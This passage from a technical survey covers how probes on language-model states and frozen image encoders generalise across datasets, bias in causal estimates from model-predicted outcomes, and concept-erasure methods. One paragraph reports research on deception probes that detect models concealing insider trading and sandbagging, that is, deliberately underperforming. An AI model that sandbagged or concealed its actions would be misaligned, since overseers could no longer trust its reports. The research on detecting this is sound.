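Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. A probe scores 1 for ranking the answers perfectly, 0 for a random ranking, and below 0 for a ranking worse than random. The table gives the results for one of the better probes, which reads a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

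| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, a probe trained on several datasets from a different task did better than one trained on a single dataset from the same task. Variety may help because a nuisance that predicts the label in one dataset often doesn't predict it in another. But even the probe trained on many datasets did worse than the probability the model assigned to its own answer, a baseline that needs no training and scored 0.57. On long answers that baseline was no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured correctness.

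Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still worked well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. The hidden states had therefore kept the information, but its relation to correctness had changed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an extreme case. Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, so they ranked answers worse than chance. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. Training on several other datasets together improved transfer, by 23 to 42 points for three of the models.

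Deception probes behave similarly. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They then expressed the role-playing vectors as 100 principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most, and used labelled target examples to choose about 14 of them. The scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832, although the weights still came only from the role-playing data. The directions that the original probe relied on most failed to transfer, and they seemed to encode surface features of the role-playing scenarios.

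*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes that estimate a language learner's proficiency. Their performance dropped by 37.9% on new collections of texts, which the paper attributes to the learners' language and the essay topics.

### Probes that held up

Some probes do transfer. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes across changes of subject, language, text generator and writing task. On shifted data, the probes beat existing detectors by 11 AUROC points, and they came close to their best performance with fewer than 100 training examples. Like the probes misled by punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset, these probes read the last token, but a quirk of one dataset's punctuation is unlikely to work across so many settings. Quaremba and colleagues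 also found that probes trained on different datasets pointed in similar directions, which suggests a shared core feature.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used a small neural network to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. A network trained on school problems did almost as well on olympiad problems as one trained on olympiad problems. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request required. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the words.

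*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes both succeeded and failed in the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction, transferred well to the others. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier given only the words was close to chance on most of the truth datasets the paper examined, which makes it less likely that such probes merely detect wording.

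But Ying and colleagues' probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as a lie. A probe trained on this role-play data scored 0.28 on ordinary truths. In ordinary datasets, a true statement is also what the user expects, so the data don't determine which of the two a probe should follow, just as when the hospital always coincides with the tumour. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works for all of them.

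Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a weighted measure of its similarity to a probe trained on the target:

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test vectors. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Since the target's own probe is nearly perfect, it makes sense that a probe whose scores correlate with it also does well. The measure explains transfer but cannot forecast it for a new population without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that population.

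### Where images and text differ

With both image and language encoders, the frozen vector often still holds the information that a failing head needs. Nuisances are easier to isolate in images, because a researcher can recompress an image or photograph the same object with two cameras without changing the correct label. In text, style is harder to separate from meaning. When a language model rewrites an exam question as a clinical note, it may also change how plausible the wrong answer sounds.

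Labels are also less stable in language than in images. A picture of a garbage truck keeps its label whatever logo is in the corner, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker was asked to do. If the probe's input includes that instruction, changing the instruction can still be a covariate shift. If the input contains only the statement, the labelling rule changes, and no head can label the statement correctly under both instructions.

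The general image encoders lost at most 7.5 points in Kauffmann and colleagues' tests with logos and people. Compression had a large effect mainly when it was correlated with the class. Language probes sometimes fell to chance after an ordinary change of dataset. The comparison isn't quite fair, because recognising a truck is easier than judging whether an answer is true, and because the blood-cell encoders lost about as much as many language probes.

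Harder image tasks show partial failures too. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) trained probes on the frozen image encoder DINOv3 to read the positions of animals in one visual style, then tested them in another. The predicted and true positions still correlated at about 0.76, but even after rescaling, the predictions explained only 16% to 31% of the variance.

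## What happens when predictions from a frozen encoder feed a causal estimate?

Many scientists use an encoder and a head to label thousands of recordings from an experiment, then report the difference between the average labels in the treated and control groups as the effect of the treatment. Mistakes unrelated to the treatment largely cancel in that difference, but mistakes correlated with the treatment don't. Since many effects are only a few percentage points, the remaining error can make the estimate badly wrong even when the model is very accurate.

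### Errors that follow the treatment

Suppose an experiment tests whether a treatment makes ants groom each other more. Each group has 1,000 short video clips. Ants groom in 100 of the control clips and 150 of the treated ones, so the true effect is 5 percentage points. Two models label the clips.

| | Control | Treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips with grooming | 100 | 150 | 5 points |
| Model 1: missed / false alarms | 10 / 30 | 40 / 10 | |
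| Model 1: clips labelled as grooming | 120 | 120 | 0 points |
| Model 2: missed / false alarms | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | |
| Model 2: clips labelled as grooming | 100 | 150 | 5 points |

Model 1 labels 95.5% of the clips correctly, but its predictions show no effect. It misses 10% of the grooming in the control group but 27% in the treated group, and most of its false alarms are in the control group. Model 2 labels only 90% of the clips correctly, but its predictions give the correct effect because its misses and false alarms cancel out within each group.

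Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, gives the general formula. Let δ₁ be the average of the true label minus the predicted label in the treated group, and δ₀ the same average in the control group. The bias of the estimated effect is then

δ₀ − δ₁.

For model 1 this is −0.02 − 0.03 = −0.05, which cancels the effect. Recording more clips would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Mozer's own concern is essays scored by language models. A new writing curriculum may produce more structured essays, which a model may score more reliably than the control group's essays.

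If the prediction errors do not vary with the treatment, they only make the causal estimate less precise. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026), which estimates trade through ports from satellite images, includes a simulation of this case. Across five true effects, the largest bias was 0.0017 log points (less than 0.2%), but the estimates varied 2.8 times as much as estimates from the real outcomes.

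### Calibration within each group

Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, study an experiment in which nobody has labelled any outcomes. The researchers know the treatment T and some covariates W, such as the day and the position of the dish, and they have a measurement X, such as a video. The outcome Y is missing. They want

E[Y | do(T = t)],

the average outcome if every unit received treatment t. In place of Y they use a prediction g(X) from a model trained on an earlier, labelled experiment, which may have tested other treatments. Ordinary prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is less ambitious, because it has some true labels from the population under study and uses them to correct the predictions.

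Cadei and colleagues call g valid if putting g(X) in place of Y leaves the average outcome under each treatment unchanged. A sufficient condition is conditional calibration:

E[Y − g(X) | T, W] = 0.

Here W is a valid adjustment set, meaning the covariates we must hold fixed to compare treated and untreated units fairly. The result follows because the effect depends on the outcomes only through their averages within each combination of T and W, and calibration makes those averages the same for Y and g(X). Cadei and colleagues also prove that the usual confidence intervals for augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) remain correct. AIPW is a standard estimator that combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives the treatment.

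In a randomised experiment, estimating the difference between group averages requires predictions to be calibrated only within each treatment group. If the analyst also adjusts for covariates to gain precision, the predictions have to be calibrated for those too. Calibration over the whole experiment isn't enough. Model 1 labels 12.0% of all clips as grooming, close to the true 12.5%, but still misses the entire effect.

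### Pen marks and a familiar-looking treatment

Two examples from the paper show how a model that does well on its training data can lose this calibration. In the first, researchers film ants in nine dishes at a time and label only the first batch. Pen marks on the floor identify each dish. If one dish belongs to the control group and its ants rarely groom, the model can learn to associate its marks with little grooming. In a later batch, the same position may hold treated ants, and the model will undercount their grooming. As in the hospital stain example, the model relies on an irrelevant cue, here because position and behaviour happen to be correlated in a small training sample.

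More data would not fix the second example. Suppose a treatment leaves a visible drop of liquid on the ant, and ants given that treatment never show a certain behaviour. The model learns to predict that any ant with a drop is not showing the behaviour. If a new experiment tests a different substance that leaves the same kind of drop but does not suppress the behaviour, the model still predicts that the behaviour is absent, and the new treatment appears to have the old one's effect. The model therefore has to predict behaviour without using signs of which treatment an ant received. Cadei and colleagues compare this to a double-blind trial, in which the people who assess the patients don't know who received what.

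### A condition on the representation

The requirement that the model be blind can be written as a condition on what the encoder keeps. Let S stand for the settings, that is, the treatment together with the adjustment covariates, and let Z = f(X) be the representation as before. The condition is

I(Z; S | Y) = 0.

Cadei and colleagues' causal lifting constraint requires the representation to contain no further information about the treatment or the covariates once the true outcome is known. They write this as I(φ(X); Z | Y) = 0, where φ is the encoder, Z is the settings (the treatment and covariates), and Y is the true outcome.

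It asks for less than minimality. The settings can reach Z only through X, so

I(Z; S | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y),

where the right-hand side is the leftover information. A representation with nothing left over therefore meets the condition for every possible choice of settings. The reverse does not hold, because Z may keep the size of the ants, the reflections on the glass and anything else that is unrelated to the settings once the outcome is known. Unlike Achille and Soatto's bound, the condition also covers nuisances that are correlated with the label, because Z may reveal the treatment as far as grooming itself reveals it. And unlike support matching, which concerns only which vectors can occur, it restricts how often they occur.

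The drawback is that someone has to specify the nuisance variables. Suppose lamp brightness is unrelated to the treatment in the labelled experiment, but in the new one the treated ants happen to sit under the brighter lamps. Hiding the treatment from the model during training doesn't remove information about the lamps from Z. Z can then reveal the treatment in the new experiment, so the condition fails in the experiment where it has to hold.

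### Carrying validity to a new experiment

The paper's main theorem says that a model trained on one experiment is valid on another if

- the effect in the new experiment could be worked out if its true outcomes were known,
- p(y|x) is the same in both experiments for every measurement that can occur in both,
- p(z|y) is the same in both,
- the head is the best possible one for the labelled experiment, and
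- the causal lifting constraint holds in the new experiment.

The second assumption is the usual covariate shift assumption. The proof also uses a sufficient representation. The treatment effect and the outcome frequency are meant to be allowed to change.

The proof uses the average prediction for units with a given true outcome y. The constraint makes this average the same in every setting, and it matches the average in the labelled experiment because p(z|y) is unchanged. The last step sets the average equal to y, which is correct only if the measurement determines the outcome. The theorem does not list this among its assumptions.

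Otherwise, the estimated effect can be too small even when all the listed assumptions hold. Suppose half of all clips in both experiments contain grooming, and that a clip's appearance correctly shows whether it contains grooming 90% of the time, in every setting. The best head outputs 0.9 for clips that look like grooming and 0.1 for the rest, so its average output is 0.82 for clips with grooming and 0.18 for clips without it. If the treatment raises grooming from 40% to 60% of clips, the average prediction rises only from 43.6% to 56.4%, giving an estimated effect of 12.8 percentage points instead of 20.

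Rambachan, Singh and Viviano (2024), in *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes*, prove that this happens generally with yes-or-no outcomes read from satellite images or phone records, under much the same independence condition. Without covariates, the estimated effect is κ times the true one, where κ is at least 0, and below 1 if the images or records leave any doubt about the outcome. In the example, κ is 0.64. With covariates, the shrinkage can differ between subgroups and even reverse the sign of the average effect. Of the papers with remotely sensed outcomes that they found in leading economics journals from 2015 to 2024, about half plugged in predictions this way.

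Their remedy divides by the shrinkage. Let H be any number computed from the image, for instance the output of a head. For a yes-or-no outcome without covariates,

effect = (average H in treated − average H in control) / (average H when Y = 1 − average H when Y = 0).

The numerator comes from the new experiment and the denominator from the labelled data. Their ratio in the example is 12.8/0.64 = 20 points. In a study of payments to Indian farmers for not burning their fields, Rambachan and colleagues estimate that plugged-in predictions understated the effect by 47%. The correction still assumes that p(x|y) is the same in both samples, which might not hold if the camera changes. The correction also becomes unreliable when H barely differs between the two outcomes.

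*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) addresses the same shrinkage in maps of poverty. A model trained on one place with a wealth score of 80, and thousands of similar-looking places with scores of about 70, will predict a score close to 70 for the first place. Pulling predictions for the treated and control groups towards the average narrows the gap between them, even in a randomised trial. The paper's method corrects the finished predictions statistically, without retraining the model or using new labels.

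### Reweighting the labelled experiment

To enforce their constraint, Cadei and colleagues reweight the training examples so that the settings no longer help to predict the outcome. They call the method deconfounded empirical risk minimisation (DERM). (Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, is ordinary training.) It is a relative of the reweighting by group that researchers use in ordinary classification. Each example with outcome y and settings s gets the weight

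w = p*(y, s) / p(y, s),

where p is the actual distribution of the training data and p* is an artificial one. Under p*, every outcome that occurs in a setting is equally common there, and a setting counts in proportion to the variance of its outcomes.

Suppose two dishes have the same number of frames, and the ants groom in 50% of the frames from dish 1 and 10% of those from dish 2. The variances of grooming are 0.25 and 0.09, so dish 1 gets 74% of the total weight and dish 2 gets 26%.

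| | Share of frames | Weight per frame | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish 1, grooming | 25% | 1.47 | 37% |
| Dish 1, no grooming | 25% | 1.47 | 37% |
| Dish 2, grooming | 5% | 2.65 | 13% |
| Dish 2, no grooming | 45% | 0.29 | 13% |

Grooming now occurs in half of the weighted frames from each dish, so the pen marks carry no information about it. A dish in which the ants never groomed would have zero variance, so the method would ignore it.

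When there are more than two outcomes, a setting may show some of them but not all, and then no weights can make it independent of the outcome. DERM keeps such settings at a reduced weight, and Cadei and colleagues accept that the model may still learn part of the spurious correlation. The weights also require settings that take only a few distinct values, which is common in designed experiments.

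### The ants

The test used a real experiment called ISTAnt. Each ten-minute video shows three ants, one of which has received a treatment, and the outcome is whether the other two groom it. Human annotators had already labelled these videos, but Cadei and colleagues used the labels only to compute a reference value. According to the labels, the treatment adds about 40 half-second clips of grooming per video, or roughly 20 seconds, which is 3.3% of the video.

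For training, they ran a similar experiment and labelled 44 videos of 30 minutes each (158,400 frames). It used different treatments that could not be told apart by eye, so the second of the two dangers above did not arise. The lighting was worse, the nest walls were higher and sometimes hid the ants, and the paint marks were different colours. A different person labelled the videos, more coarsely, and counted pauses of up to a second as grooming.

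Cadei and colleagues trained a small neural network on the output of each of five pretrained image encoders, including DINOv2 and two versions of CLIP. They compared DERM with ordinary training and with two kinds of invariance training, IRM and vREx. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) had suggested IRM and vREx for the ant videos when part of the same experiment has labels. For each combination of encoder and training method, they kept the settings with the least bias on the training experiment among those with accuracy above 80% on a small validation set. A model with accuracy just above 80% can be wrong on six times as many frames as the treatment affects.

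Ordinary training consistently underestimated the effect or missed it. The two invariance methods did better, but some of their estimates were wrong. Only DERM gave a correct result with all five encoders, and it was the only method that always got the sign of the effect right.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one target experiment, and an estimate counted as correct if its 95% confidence interval overlapped the interval from the human labels by about a third, which is easier for wide intervals. If some frames were hard to read, shrinkage could also have caused ordinary training's underestimates, so pen marks and lighting may not fully explain them.

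The encoders stayed frozen, so any trace of the pen marks was still in their vectors. If the constraint held at all, it held only for the layers that Cadei and colleagues trained on top.

### Coloured digits

A simulation with handwritten digits makes it possible to set the true effect. The treatment is the colour of the pen, and the outcome is the digit a person writes. In the training data, a white pen raises the average digit by 1.5. In the new populations it has either no effect or a smaller one (1.2 or 0.75), so a model that predicts the digit from the pen colour instead of the shape will overestimate the effect. Background colour and margin width also influence the digit. Wide margins appear in 2% of the training images, 5% or 20% of the images in the "soft" shifts, and 50% in the "hard" ones.

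The table gives the bias of the estimated effect, averaged over 50 repetitions. For these results, the researchers trained a whole network from scratch, without a pretrained encoder.

| Training method | Same population | No effect, soft | No effect, hard | Smaller effect, soft | Smaller effect, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| vREx | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
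| IRM | 0.01 | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| DERM | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Ordinary training gave correct estimates in its original population but badly wrong ones elsewhere. Under the first soft shift, its estimate was more than half of the effect in the original population, although the true effect was now zero. DERM removed most of the bias under the soft shifts, but its estimates in the fourth column varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.27. It also introduced a small bias in the original population, where the correlations it discards still held.

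DERM failed under the hard shifts, with a bias of 0.75 where the true value is zero. Half of the new images have wide margins, compared with only about 200 of the 10,000 training images. The training data also have the gap described above, since digits over 3 occur only when at least two of the three settings are on. No weighting of such data can make the digit independent of the settings.

Cadei and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other causal estimators. With ordinary training under the first soft shift, the bias stayed between 0.81 and 0.86 for every estimator, so using a more sophisticated one did not correct for the bad predictions.

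### What anyone can check without labels

The method's main limit, which its inventors acknowledge, is that nobody can verify conditional calibration or the constraint in the new experiment without labelling some of its data. The method assumes that a representation that contains no information about the settings in one experiment will contain none in the next, and that this property is more likely to transfer than calibration itself.

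*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the labelled experiment to check whether a model's predictions still depend on the treatment once the true outcome is known. The paper applies this check to 2,400 models for the ant videos. Among those with more than 80% accuracy, models that failed the check had a significantly larger error in the estimated effect (p = 0.0047). That p-value treats the models as independent, although they all learned from the same ants. Still, the result suggests a better way to choose between accurate models than accuracy alone. The check needs true outcomes, so it cannot be used on unlabelled videos.

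Rambachan and colleagues' formula gives a partial test of their assumptions. If the assumptions hold, every choice of H, the summary of the images, should give the same effect, so an analyst can compute the effect from two different summaries and compare the results. A clear disagreement means that some assumption is false, but agreement is weaker evidence that they all hold, because two summaries of the same images may share a bias.

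A modest number of labels from the new experiment helps much more, provided that they come from both groups. Mozer shows that a single correction computed from all the labels leaves the bias at δ₀ − δ₁ however many labels there are, because it shifts both groups by the same amount. For model 1, it would add half a point to each group, and the estimated effect would still be zero. Separate corrections subtract 2 points from the control group and add 3 to the treated group, which recovers the true effect of 5. In a large experiment with model 1's error rates and 200 labelled clips per group, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, compared with 3.3 using the labelled clips alone. An effect of 5 points would still be only just detectable.

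Experiments that measure the same units before and after a treatment can avoid bias from prediction errors in another way. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) points out that a model's errors cancel if they have the same average at both times, and uses a small labelled sample of treated units to correct them if they don't. *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis* (2026) warns that a model with a good overall fit can still miss the effect of a treatment. It may explain most of the variation in wealth between villages, yet its predictions may hardly change when one village becomes richer. The paper recommends training only on untreated units and labelling a subsample both before and after the intervention, to check whether the predictions change when the outcomes do.

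## Can the unwanted information be removed from an encoder's features?

A head can't rely on the hospital if its input no longer reveals the hospital. One can try to remove this information by editing the finished vectors, training a small bottleneck around the frozen encoder, or lightly retraining the encoder. Stain normalisation, batch correction and re-standardisation had the narrower aim of making different sites look alike, and they only partly reduced medical encoders' errors.

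### Erasing a direction

Projection methods assume that a nuisance corresponds to a few directions in the vector space, and they remove those directions from the vectors. An early method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe to predict the nuisance, removes the direction of the probe's weights, and repeats this until a new probe fails. This can also remove much other information. When Belrose and colleagues (2023) used it to remove part-of-speech information from the vectors of the language model BERT, twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions in one step.

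LEACE relies on the fact that no linear head can predict the nuisance better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (such as cross-entropy or squared error), if and only if the vectors have the same mean in every nuisance group. Equal means are sufficient because they give a linear head the same average score in every group. With a convex loss, the head's average loss within a group is at least the loss of that average score, so a head that always outputs the average score does at least as well.

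To equalise the means, LEACE whitens the vectors, removes the directions in which the whitened vectors covary with the nuisance, and then reverses the whitening:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − E[Z]).

W is the whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses it, and P projects onto the directions to remove. Among all linear edits that meet the condition, this one moves the vectors least on average. Fitting it requires a sample of slides with recorded hospitals, but it can then be applied to new slides without knowing their hospitals. For two hospitals, it removes a single dimension.

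### When the two directions overlap

Suppose the encoder records tumour status y and hospital a, each coded as −1 or +1, in separate components:

z₁ = y + noise, z₂ = a + noise,

with a noise variance of 0.25 in each. In the 90% population, y and a have a correlation of 0.8. The tumour component therefore also covaries with the hospital, and the covariance of the vector with a is (0.8, 1). LEACE removes this direction, which points almost as much towards the tumour as towards the hospital. All that remains for a linear head is

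t = z₁ − 0.8z₂.

Ignoring the noise, t is 0.2 for tumour slides from hospital 1 and 1.8 for tumour slides from hospital 0. For healthy slides, it is −1.8 at hospital 1 and −0.2 at hospital 0. The mean at hospital 1 is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 0, and the mean at hospital 0 is also 0, so the guarantee holds. But the four values are all different, so a nonlinear head can identify the hospital perfectly. Even the simple rule "hospital 1 if t is positive" is right for 90% of slides. This is consistent with the guarantee because accuracy is not a convex loss. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would learn to make a constant prediction, which would wrongly suggest that the hospital information had been removed.

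The edit also damages the tumour signal. In the table, a least-squares head learns from unlimited source data after each edit.

| Features | Error in source | Error on balanced target |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| LEACE | 34% | 19% |
| Erasure within each class | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For the most common slides, LEACE shrinks the tumour signal from 1 to 0.2 while the noise grows slightly. The last row shows the result of removing only the direction that separates the hospitals among slides with the same tumour status. That direction is (0, 1), so removing it leaves the tumour component unchanged. Fitting LEACE on a balanced sample would have the same effect, because the damage comes from the correlation between hospital and tumour status in the data used to fit it.

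The tumour and hospital directions can also overlap in the encoder itself. If a change of hospital moved the vectors along (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), even an eraser fitted on balanced data would leave only 0.8 of the tumour signal. The error would then be 5.5% instead of 2.3%.

### Erasure on real encoders

The gap between linear and nonlinear heads is just as wide in practice. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four frozen encoders and 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs. On new images, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an average AUROC of about 0.55, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90.

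They also prove that the problem in the tissue example is unavoidable when label and nuisance are correlated. The covariance between the vector and the nuisance is the sum of the average covariance within the classes and a part that comes from differences between the classes. Erasure makes this sum zero. If the two classes still have different mean vectors, the second part is not zero, so the first cannot be zero either, and a linear model can still predict the hospital from the vector within at least one class. Avoiding this requires giving up the linear signal about the label.

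He and colleagues propose the within-class erasure in the last row of the table above, which requires both labels for each image in the fitting sample. They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung. The table gives AUROC for a frozen encoder pretrained on chest X-rays.

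| What the head predicts | Unedited | LEACE | Erasure within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear head | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Same head, only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Within-class erasure avoided three quarters of LEACE's loss for the linear head and hid the tube as poorly as LEACE did. The second row matters most for covariate shift, because a head that relies on tubes cannot use them in images without one. Erasure should have been most likely to help there, but both versions lowered the score. All the images came from one hospital, so this is not a test on a new population. In the face photographs, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly correlated, the within-class version had an advantage only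 for the most strongly correlated third of pairs.

Retraining the head can undo much of what erasure achieved. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, which a head used to predict each person's profession. Without retraining, the gap between men and women in how often the head predicted the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the head on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. The retrained case is the relevant one for a laboratory that erases hospital information from an encoder's features and then trains a head.

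A more careful projection doesn't help a refitted head much. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed a projection that erases the nuisance while preserving the covariance between vector and label. They also prove that two projections which remove the same directions give identical predictions once a linear head is refitted without a penalty. Their method can therefore make a difference only if the head is refitted with a penalty or keeps its old weights.

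### Separating the bird from the background

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) selected components of a frozen vector instead of deleting one direction. Using Waterbirds and three encoders, they scored each component by how strongly it responded to the bird's pixels rather than the background's, and kept the highest-scoring ones. This raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% for ResNet-50, an older network, but brought no real gain for DINOv2. DINOv2's individual components mix bird and background, so deleting components can't remove the background information, even when the background pixels are known exactly.

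If the mixing is linear, a linear transformation can undo it. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore trained a linear autoencoder, which multiplies the frozen vector by a matrix and splits the result into three parts. One part has to predict the bird, another the background, and the third holds whatever else it takes to rebuild the original vector. The loss is

bird loss + background loss + 10 × rebuilding error + 50 × dependence,

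where the last term measures the statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. They resampled the training photographs so that all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Otherwise a perfect bird part and a perfect background part would have been correlated, and the last term would have punished the right answer. The method needs a background label for every training photograph.

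They then fitted linear heads on the bird part alone and on its 20 main directions of variation. The last column of the table shows their benchmark, a head trained on unedited vectors from photographs in which land and water backgrounds were equally common.

| Encoder | Unedited | Bird part | Bird part, 20 directions | Unedited, balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 78.7 | 81.7 | 82.9 |
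| RegNetY | 83.5 | 87.4 | 90.4 | 94.1 |
| DINOv2 | 88.5 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 94.6 |

Worst-group accuracy rose for every encoder, and for two of the three it came within about one percentage point of the benchmark. But the benchmark head reached its accuracy with the background still in its input. The choice of encoder also mattered more than removing information, since DINOv2 with nothing removed did better than ResNet-50 after both steps.

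Later work looked for background information in CLIP and similar encoders with less supervision. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites each CLIP vector as a combination of a few named concepts. Deleting concepts such as "bamboo" raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48% to 60%. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) replaced the ten internal components most associated with location with their average values, and worst-group accuracy improved for every model tested. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces how concepts feed into one another across CLIP's layers and automatically selects which ones to delete. It reports a gain of 23%, compared with 5% for sparse autoencoders.

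Waterbirds may no longer be a demanding test. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped it because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to pick up the correlation. Darbinyan and colleagues' figures suggest that DINOv2 still relies on it somewhat, but not enough to leave much to remove.

### A layer that charges for information

All of these methods except the individual scoring of components target a nuisance by name or by label. A bottleneck doesn't. The variational information bottleneck, which Alemi and colleagues introduced in 2017, can serve as an extra layer between a frozen encoder and the head. For each image, the layer computes a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of its outputs and then draws the output at random from that normal distribution. Training minimises

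cross-entropy + β Σ ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

with the sum over the outputs. The second term measures how far each output's distribution lies from a standard normal, and its average over images is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The noise keeps this quantity finite. Here β multiplies the compression term. An output with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 costs nothing, because it is the same pure noise for every image.

Suppose one output records the hospital with μ = ±0.9 and σ² = 0.19. Its penalty is 0.83 nats, or 0.083 after multiplication by a β of 0.1. If another output already gives the tumour status perfectly, the hospital doesn't lower the cross-entropy on the source, and training reduces the loss by 0.083 by turning the hospital output into noise. But if the encoder has lost the tumour status, knowing the hospital lowers the cross-entropy by up to 0.37 nats in the 90% population. The layer then keeps the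 hospital as a shortcut, just as compression keeps the colour of the digits in coloured MNIST.

### Bottlenecks at every layer

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer-Wise Information Allocation for Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, apply the same idea inside the encoder. They start from visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights of a vision transformer frozen but feeds each layer a few extra trained vectors, called prompts, alongside the image patches. The prompts change what the later layers compute. Ordinary prompt tuning trains them only to get the labels right. Li and colleagues add three terms to the loss:

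- a compression term, which penalises correlations between the features within a layer
- a sufficiency term, which compares how far images of one class spread with how far the classes lie apart
- a path term, which penalises a layer whose balance of the two is much worse than the previous layer's

Optional trained gates control how much weight each layer gives to compression relative to sufficiency. None of this requires nuisance labels. The elements were tested on VTAB-1k, a collection of image datasets divided into natural, specialised and structured tasks. Ordinary prompts averaged 81.6% accuracy on the natural tasks, 84.7% on the specialised ones and 59.8% on the structured ones. The table shows how many percentage points each version gained over these averages.

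| Added to ordinary prompts | Natural | Specialised | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression only | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Sufficiency only | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Both | +1.2 | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| Both, with path term | +1.4 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Both, with path term and gates | +1.6 | +1.3 | +3.8 |

Every element helps a little, and compression helps most on the structured tasks, where the total gain is 3.8 points. This is a safer estimate of what the bottleneck contributes than the 8.2-point gain suggested by the paper's main comparison. That comparison lists ordinary deep prompts at only 55.0, almost 5 points below the baseline in the ablation.

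The compression term is also a loose substitute for I(X;Z), as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It reduces repetition among features, which isn't the same as removing information about the image. A layer that held tumour and hospital in two uncorrelated components would have zero penalty but a full bit of leftover information. If the two were correlated, mixing them into two new, uncorrelated components would remove the penalty without losing any information.

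### Retraining the encoder

Editing the final feature vector is a late correction, and Wang and Lu (2026) argue in *Inference Dynamics* that correcting at a fixed late stage may change the output without removing the dependence on a visual cue that has built up. They compared each image with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the background. At one layer at a time, they replaced the network's values at the cue's location with those from the copy. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers, but not in deep layers, because the effect had spread to other locations. Their own correction chooses a layer for each image, but it needs a mask that shows where the cue is.

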